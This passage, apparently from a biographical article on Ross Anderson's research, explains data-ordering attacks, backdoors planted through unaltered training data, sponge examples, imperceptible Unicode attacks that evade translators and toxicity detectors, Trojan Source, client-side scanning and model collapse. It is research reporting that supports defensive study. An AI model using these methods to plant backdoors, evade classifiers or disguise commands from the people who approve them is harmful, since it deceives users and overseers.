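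The attack's effect varied between experiments. In a variant that resampled the data at every epoch, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, although rearranging individual photographs still lowered it by more than 50. On a network that classified news articles, reordering batches made almost no difference. In another test the attacker interfered only during the tenth epoch, and in one case the network's accuracy was still three points lower at the hundredth.

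The group also planted backdoors with unaltered data. They picked ordinary photographs whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of photographs carrying a secret mark. When the attacker could see the network, the mark later produced the chosen answer 91% of the time, compared with more than 99% with altered data. It did so at most 68% of the time when the attacker lacked that access. Both results varied widely with the answer the attacker chose, and both were for a mark that covered the whole image. A second mark, made of white lines, worked at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

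Anderson's favourite illustration was a credit-scoring system, which he described on Light Blue Touchpaper. A company that wanted the system to be secretly sexist could collect records representative of the whole population, so that an auditor who checked them would find nothing wrong, but start the training with the records of ten rich men and ten poor women.

The simplest version has one weight, w, which starts at 0 and links sex (+1 for a man, −1 for a woman) to wealth (+1 for rich, −1 for poor). Each person moves w a tenth of the way towards the value that would predict that person's wealth correctly. That value is 1 for a rich man or a poor woman, so if the first twenty people are all one or the other, w rises to 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88, and the model treats being male as strong evidence of wealth. If sex and wealth are unrelated in the remaining records, each later person moves w,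 on average, a tenth of the way back towards 0, and after twenty more people it falls to about 0.11.

A model this simple would soon lose its bias. A deep network might keep it, because its many weights can settle into many different states, and the early examples can influence which one it reaches. The tenth-epoch test shows that bad ordering can have lasting effects, but it used a full epoch of badly ordered data. Twenty people would not fill one batch in the experiments, which held at least 32 items. The example explains the principle well, but Shumailov and colleagues ran their tests on photographs and news articles, not credit records.

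As a defence, they proposed requiring developers to show where the randomness used in training came from. Cryptographers had long known that an attacker who controls a random number generator can defeat a sound cipher. A later paper by Anderson's group, *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, examined randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. Smoothing relies on the noise having a particular statistical pattern. Anderson reported that the tests long used to approve generators for cryptographic keys were inadequate for such uses.

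### Sponge examples

In 2020, a year before the group showed that badly ordered data can waste the time spent on training, *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues) described a way to waste a trained model's time and energy. NIST's draft guide to machine learning attacks then mentioned availability but gave no example of an attack on it. By Anderson's own later count, about half a dozen of his group's attacks entered NIST's taxonomy.

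A sponge example is an input that takes far more energy or time to process than an ordinary input of the same size. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and common words need fewer tokens than unusual ones. "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 letters and takes four tokens. A typo raises this to seven, and a string of 16 letters and slashes can take 16. A translation model also produces its output one token at a time and uses the earlier tokens to compute each new one, so a long output requires especially heavy computation. In vision models, many units normally output zero, and some chips save energy by skipping the zeros, so an image that activates more units uses more energy.

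The group searched for sponge examples with a genetic algorithm. They started with random inputs, measured how much energy or time each one used, kept the top tenth, combined and altered them, and repeated. On several translation models, very short inputs increased energy use and delay by factors of roughly 25 to 30. On a task that involved judging whether sentences were grammatical, energy use only doubled, and on vision models it rose by just 1–3%. Random text used more energy than ordinary text in every language task, so an attacker could do some damage without any search.

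They then tried the method on Microsoft's Azure translation service, knowing nothing about its internal design. An ordinary request took about 1 millisecond, while some 50-character inputs took up to 6 seconds, and the service sometimes returned thousands of characters. The well-known factor of 6,000 therefore compares an average request with the worst one they found. The group paid for the experiments, which took about 200,000 queries, and ran them at night, when the data centre was easier to cool. They told Microsoft and worked with the company to add sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by MITRE, an American research organisation.

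As a defence, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much time or energy ordinary inputs use and stopping any computation that goes well beyond that. This protects a phone's battery but is less useful for a self-driving car, which must still detect what is in front of it when the computation stops. They recommended designing such systems for the worst case and providing a fallback. Limiting the number of requests per user, a common protection for online services, is not enough when a single request can use so much time or energy.

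Others soon extended the attack. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, planted the weakness during training, so that every later input took more energy to process. Their attack could cancel almost all the benefit of energy-saving hardware, and they found that repairing a poisoned model might be too expensive for most users. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) surveys variants that target language models, object detectors and networks that adjust their effort to the input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies the idea to spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses.

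The problem tends to return because engineers keep finding ways to save work on typical inputs, which widens the gap between the typical case and the worst one. Today's large language models still generate text token by token, so longer outputs take more computation, and limiting output length contains the damage without removing the cause.

### Bad Characters

While working on sponge examples, the group noticed that a few Chinese characters in a Russian text could stall its translation into English. Anderson's student Nicholas Boucher investigated what other characters might do. The Unicode standard assigns a number to each of more than 140,000 characters, and a language model receives these numbers rather than the displayed text that a person sees. Some characters look identical to each other. Others are invisible, or control whether text runs left to right, as in English, or right to left,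 as in Arabic.

In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues studied four ways of altering text: invisible characters, lookalike letters, reordered text and characters that delete their neighbours. Replacing one letter of "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike made Google's translator return the Russian word for "father". A sentence that appeared to request a payment to account 1234 was translated into French with account 4321. A detector rated an insult 96.8% likely to be toxic, but only 8.2% after it was altered in a way that readers could not see.

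The group used the same breeding method to find the most damaging changes and tested models and commercial services from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. One hidden change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three could make most models useless.

Spammers had already been hiding invisible characters in their messages for years. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which appeared two months before *Bad Characters*, had used 24 such characters against commercial text-analysis services. Boucher and colleagues wrote that theirs was the first class of imperceptible attacks on modern language models, a claim that overlooks this work. Their contribution was to cover more kinds of change to the text and more tasks.

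Developers can defend a model by cleaning text before the model receives it, as web developers have long done with form entries, but a service for Arabic or Hebrew speakers cannot simply discard the characters that control text direction. The group also suggested turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software, so that the model would receive what a person sees. Anderson later reported that this did not work very well either, citing the group's follow-up paper, *When Vision Fails*.

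The attack is still part of routine testing. The tool garak, which checks language models for weaknesses, includes a probe that tries all four kinds of change. This suggests that testers still take the problem seriously, but it does not establish how often the newest models fail.

### Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson then applied the same trick to compilers, which turn the code people write into machine instructions. Compilers normally reject stray control characters but allow them in quoted text and in comments, which are notes for human readers. *Trojan Source* showed that direction controls in those places could rearrange how a whole line appeared on the screen, so that a reviewer would see one valid program while the compiler processed another. In one example, the displayed code withdrew money from Alice's bank account and left her with 50, but she still had 100 after the program ran.

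They made working examples in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python and Rust. The weakness was the same one they had found in translators, though the compilers for these languages were not part of machine learning systems. It threatened the software supply chain in particular, because one altered component can end up in thousands of products and human review is the main protection against this. Anderson told KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, that the characters also survived copying and pasting, so a developer could import a hidden flaw by accident.

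Boucher and Anderson recommended that compilers reject any direction control that does not end within the same comment or quotation. Editors could also make the characters visible. Some maintainers objected that separate checking tools, not compilers, should look for suspicious text. Boucher and Anderson replied that there was a precedent, because Rust's compiler already warned about lookalike letters.

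They gave suppliers 99 days to prepare before publishing, and many of the largest compilers, editors and code repositories added defences. No official language specification had changed by the time of the final paper. After publication, open-source contributors found a further variant, which used an invisible character to keep a comment from closing.

The flaw affected many products at once, which gave researchers an unusual chance to compare how suppliers dealt with the same report. *Talking Trojan* (2022) compared companies with nonprofit organisations, and companies that handled the report themselves with those that paid an outside firm. A Light Blue Touchpaper post about the study, also titled *Talking Trojan*, distinguished suppliers that patched quickly, patched reluctantly or did not patch at all. It also distinguished those that paid rewards for the discovery from those that dodged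 liability. Anderson's work on security economics gives a likely reason for the reluctance. A maintainer who adds a check has to handle complaints about false alarms, while the losses from a hidden flaw fall mostly on other people.

Trojan Source has become relevant to AI again because models now write and run code. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists it among the threats to AI coding agents. These agents often require a person to approve risky commands, and hidden text-direction characters could make the command on the screen differ from the one that runs.

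### Securing the whole system

Anderson treated a model as one component of a computer system. The attacks above reached the model through its training data, its random numbers, the hardware it ran on and the encoding of its inputs. Similar attacks could deceive the compiler that builds the surrounding software. He wanted engineers to build secure systems that use classifiers, rather than expect the classifier itself to be secure. In his 2021 lecture he complained that machine learning enthusiasts ignored the need to plan for the worst case, which systems engineers had understood for decades.

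Anderson did not expect perfect protection. He argued that people cannot all live in castles and drive armoured cars, so they learn to notice danger and respond to it, and that machines would need something similar. He therefore preferred alarms to hardened models, and wanted alarms at every stage from the training data to the output.

An alarm only helps if the system can respond to it safely. Draft safety standards of the time required a confused self-driving car to slow to a stop in its lane and alert the driver. Stopping is better than misreading a road sign at speed, but an attacker who can set off the alarm can stop the car whenever he likes. The approach suits a translation service better, because rejecting a suspicious sentence does little harm.

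Anderson also saw uses for attack methods. In 2021 his student David Khachaturov worked with Shumailov on "markpainting", which protects photographs from software that removes objects and fills the gap. They altered a picture slightly so that the software would fill the gap with an image of their choice, such as the *Mona Lisa*. This could make forgeries obvious or copyright marks hard to remove. The technique worked best when they knew which program it had to defeat, and making the marks effective against other programs took more effort.

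## Edinburgh, AI policy and model collapse, 2021–2026

In February 2021 Anderson took up a chair at the University of Edinburgh for one day a week, while keeping his Cambridge post and continuing to live in Cambridge. According to Stajano, he wanted the second chair because Cambridge would make him retire at 67, while Edinburgh had no retirement age. He taught a new security engineering course to Edinburgh's master's students and fourth-year undergraduates. He could also take on doctoral students at Edinburgh, whereas his approaching retirement had stopped him from admitting any more at Cambridge.

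IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, gave him its Kristian Beckman award in 2021. Masaryk University in Brno awarded him an honorary doctorate the next year, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh elected him a Fellow in 2023.

### The retirement dispute

Britain phased out default retirement ages in 2011, but an employer could keep one if it was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Cambridge kept one for its academics, who had to leave at the end of the academic year in which they turned 67. Cambridge University Reporter's *Joint Report of the Council and the General Board* (2024) listed four aims: fairness between generations, succession planning, innovation in research, and academic freedom. Academic freedom was included because, without a fixed retirement age, the university might have wanted to review academics' performance throughout their careers, and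 many feared that administrators would use such reviews to sack people for their academic views.

Anderson sat on the university's Council when it reviewed the rule in 2016 but did little to oppose it. In his *Complaint* (2023) to the Commissary, an official who can overturn unlawful university decisions, he explained that a senior administrator had assured members that productive professors could stay as long as they raised grant money. He later tried to apply for a grant to run the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre from 2020 to 2025, but the university refused to let him because the grant would outlast his employment. He argued that a retired historian can still use the library and write books, but a scientist needs grants to pay a research team, so the rule damaged scientists' careers from their early sixties.

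In March 2023 an employment tribunal ruled against Oxford's forced retirement rule, partly because Oxford lacked data on how many vacancies the rule had created. Cambridge's Council declined to suspend its own rule during a review, and Anderson's post ended that September. He then worked one day a week each for Cambridge and Edinburgh. He told Times Higher Education, in *Professor to sue Cambridge over 'forced retirement' rules* (2023), that he was still producing "a dozen good papers a year" and intended to claim unfair dismissal and discrimination. His advisers had warned that he would be lucky to get a hearing in 2025.

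In spring 2024 the university's review group reported that 47.2% of the academics who gave up their posts between 2013 and 2023 did so at the retirement age. It predicted that abolishing it would mean about 28 fewer openings a year for younger academics over the next decade. Four Council members objected that the 47.2% figure showed the effect of the rule only if everyone who left at 67 would otherwise have stayed. Anderson had instead relied on a comparison in which Oxford and Cambridge created no more new posts than 21 similar universities without a retirement age. Both findings could be true, since a university can also create posts by expanding.

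Members of the university voted in July 2024. On first preferences, 1,699 wanted to raise the retirement age to 69, 900 wanted to abolish it and 899 wanted no change. After the second preferences of those who wanted no change were counted, raising the age won by 2,269 to 930, according to Cambridge University Reporter's *Result of ballot on Grace 2 of 12 June 2024 (EJRA)* (2024). Anderson had thought it "extremely likely" that the retirement age would be abolished or changed by as much as a rise to 75. His evidence included a poll of 50 professors, 70% of whom favoured abolition, but the electorate extended well beyond professors. Under the new rule he could have kept his post until September 2025.

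### Client-side scanning

Anderson's main policy campaign in these years concerned client-side scanning and grew out of the old dispute over key escrow. Many messaging services now use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. Client-side scanning gets around this by having software on the user's device search for banned material before the device encrypts or sends it. In August 2021 Apple announced that before uploading photographs to iCloud, iPhones would compare them with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. The British and American governments and the European Commission were also promoting forms of scanning.

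Anderson and 13 other security researchers replied that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Supporters regarded scanning as a compromise because it left the encryption intact, but the researchers argued that encryption gives little privacy if software has already inspected the message. A scanner on a company's server can examine only what people upload, but one on a phone could be extended to everything stored there. Its search list could also grow from abuse images to political material, and users would have no easy way to find out.

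They also doubted that it would work against determined offenders. Anyone with a phone would have a copy of the scanner to experiment on, and could alter a banned picture until it no longer matched. A malicious person could also make harmless pictures that set off an alarm. Both are adversarial examples of the kind Anderson's group had been studying since 2018. Apple abandoned its plan in December 2022.

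Two British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, made the case for client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* in July 2022. They said that end-to-end encryption would deprive companies of their usual ways of finding abuse, and that they knew of no reason why client-side scanning could not be made safe in many of the situations where children were at risk. Anderson replied that October in *Chat Control or Child Protection?*. He pointed out that the proposed British and European laws would require software to detect not only known images but also grooming or terrorist recruitment in text, which he thought was beyond the technology of the time. He also argued that protecting children depends on local police, social workers and teachers, and that artificial intelligence could not replace them.

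Even a fairly accurate classifier has trouble with rare offences. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people send a billion messages a day, that 1,000 of them are attempts at grooming, and that the software detects 90% of these. It will catch 900. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags an innocent message:

| Innocent messages flagged (illustrative) | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
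|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |

In general, if p is the proportion of messages that are criminal, t the proportion of those detected and f the proportion of innocent messages flagged, then

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When p is very small, f has to be very small too, or innocent people will account for nearly all the alarms. This is a strong argument against scanning text. It is weaker against matching known images, where false alarms are much rarer and a company can wait for several matches before reporting anyone. Waiting helps less with text, because an innocent couple whose messages trigger one false alarm will probably trigger another. For image matching, possible evasion and misuse are more serious objections than false alarms.

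Britain's Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, allows the regulator, Ofcom, to order services to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ministers told Parliament that Ofcom would use this power only where scanning was technically feasible. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt end-to-end encrypted services from the EU's proposed scanning law. The vote only settled the Parliament's negotiating position, but Anderson called it "our big policy win of 2023" and wrote that the regulation had failed. The member states agreed their position in November 2025, dropping compulsory scanning but allowing companies to continue scanning voluntarily. The two sides then had to negotiate a final text.

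Anderson also opposed a rule in the EU's Digital Markets Act that requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller rivals. He and a colleague argued that connecting the services would create many new opportunities for attack. In his CV, he called the rule "clearly designed to undermine end-to-end encryption". The law's stated purpose was to promote competition, which he supported elsewhere.

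### Comments on AI policy

Some of Anderson's comments on AI policy were about control of data. He criticised the Royal Free Hospital in London for giving Google DeepMind a million patients' records that the company should not have had, a case his postdoctoral researcher Julia Powles had exposed. His CV lists DeepMind as a consultancy client. In June 2023 he wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper that text from language models would pollute the web, giving an advantage to companies that had already collected their training data.

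In March 2024 Mori asked Anderson what he would change if he had political power. He named consumer protection, competition and privacy, which he said kept coming up in disputes between big firms and small ones, monopolies and consumers, and the police and technology companies. He did not mention a law on AI or the risk that advanced AI might escape human control, but the question was general, so his answer is not evidence of his views on either.

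### Model collapse

The blog post of June 2023 introduced *The Curse of Recursion*, a paper in which Shumailov, Anderson and four colleagues asked what would happen once models learned mostly from the output of earlier models. *Nature* published a revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in July 2024 (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The revised paper defined model collapse as a process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. A model first loses rare material, the "tails" of the original data (early collapse), and later produces output that has little variety and bears little resemblance to that data (late collapse).

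They identified three sources of error, which can accumulate over the generations:

- **Sampling.** A finite set of examples may leave out rare items by chance.
- **Limited models.** A model may be too simple to represent the data, as when it fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
- **Imperfect training.** Stochastic gradient descent, or the goal the engineers set for it, may favour some answers over others even with unlimited data.

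Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. If a model only reproduces the word frequencies in its training text, a word that makes up one in every 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing when the model generates 1,000 words. If the word is missing, the next model, trained on that output, gives it a probability of zero, and it can never return. If this continues for long enough with samples of the same size, every word but one disappears.

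The same thing happens with a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. Take 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them, take 100 numbers from that one, and repeat. The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable. It measures their spread around their own average, which is always at least as close to them as the true average is, so it slightly underestimates the variance:

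expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance = 0.99 × old variance

After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The median is lower, about 13% by a standard approximation, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the average.

The theorem in *Nature* used an unbiased estimate, which corrects the 1% error. The variance in any one run still shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the expected variance stays the same only because fewer and fewer runs have larger and larger variances. The theorem assumes that each generation trains only on the output of the one before. *Author Correction* (2025), by Shumailov and colleagues, amended the sentence that stated this condition. As first printed, the sentence had set the share of newly generated data to zero.

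They tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next generation of the model on the results. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token, so lower is better. The original model scored 115 on the articles before training on them and 34 afterwards. Training later generations only on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. However, the models that kept original data also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

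Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. In one well-known example, a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation. But even the worst scores were much better than the original 115, so the models had kept much of what they had learned. The group generated the text with a method that searches for highly probable continuations, which probably made rare material disappear faster. They expected larger models to behave the same way but did not test any, because of the cost.

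### Replies to the collapse result

The main objection is that new text on the web does not erase the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. Replacement made language models steadily worse, as Shumailov and colleagues had found, but accumulation avoided this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is E, then after n generations

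- with replacement, error = E × n
- with accumulation, error ≤ E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < 1.65E

When data accumulates, the nth batch is 1/n of the total, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/n as much and adds 1/n² to the squared error. The sum of these terms never reaches 1.65. But the training set keeps growing, so each generation takes more compute to train. The result shows that accumulation limits the harm from synthetic data, but not that such data improves a model.

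Collapse may also be slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the time a simple model takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Common words would survive for a very long time, while a name that occurred twice could disappear almost at once. A bell curve loses its spread over about as many generations as there are samples in each, so with a million samples it would take about a million generations.

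Researchers disagree partly about what "model collapse" means. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in the research literature and argued that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all earlier data. Keeping earlier data as new data is added prevents collapse in the sense of errors growing without limit. The bound on average error does not settle whether a model loses rare material, because it could do so while its average error stayed low. Anderson's group had included both effects in its definition of collapse.

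Researchers have since studied more realistic settings. Companies train models on each other's output as well as their own, and *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) found that this can teach a model things missing from its own data, but can also make different models more alike. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) studied image generators, which increasingly copied their training pictures over successive generations. Choosing more varied synthetic pictures for training reduced the problem. The same paper reviews theoretical work in which stability requires real data to remain a substantial share of the training set. This is a stricter condition than accumulation, where that share keeps falling.

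*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a related process in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own output without retraining. Sentence variety can increase or decrease during this process, so the results should not be counted as evidence for or against model collapse.

### Two forecasts

Anderson spoke to Mori about model collapse and the future of cybersecurity on 12 March 2024. He said that if GPT-3's output helped train GPT-4, and so on, then by GPT-7 or GPT-8 "you've got gibberish". He compared this to training a machine on Mozart. The first machine writes something like Salieri, the next one learns from that music, and by the third or fourth generation the result is "either vapid elevator music or horrible beeps and squawks".

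OpenAI had not released a GPT-7 by early December 2026, so Anderson's forecast has not reached its end point. But the gradual decline that should have come first has not happened. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is far more capable than the GPT-4 models of early 2024. Anderson's forecast assumed that developers would keep scraping the web indiscriminately, but they can keep their older data, filter what they collect and choose synthetic examples for quality. The models' improvement therefore counts against his forecast but does not contradict the mathematics.

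His forecast about cybersecurity was more cautious. He said many people hoped that language models would make attack or defence easier, but "so far that doesn't seem to be happening". He expected mostly incremental changes over the next five years, as people on both sides used AI as a personal assistant, but thought a radical change quite possible and gave ransomware as an example. He and his colleagues had surveyed the cost of cybercrime in 2010 and 2017 and found that its pattern had hardly changed, even though people had moved to phones, cloud services and social media. He concluded that crime depends more on law and economics than on technology. Then Bitcoin gave criminals a practical way to collect large ransoms, and ransomware became a major industry.

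By late 2026 AI was finding software flaws in large numbers. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, but if that share stays constant as the number of flaws grows, they will exploit more of them. The small share therefore does not by itself support Anderson's view that new technology does little to change crime. He allowed for radical change, and AI has radically changed how flaws are found, but it is less clear whether it has changed the business of cybercrime as much as Bitcoin did.

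Anderson was still teaching at both universities in the 2023–24 academic year. He died suddenly at 67 on 28 March 2024, sixteen days after the interview.
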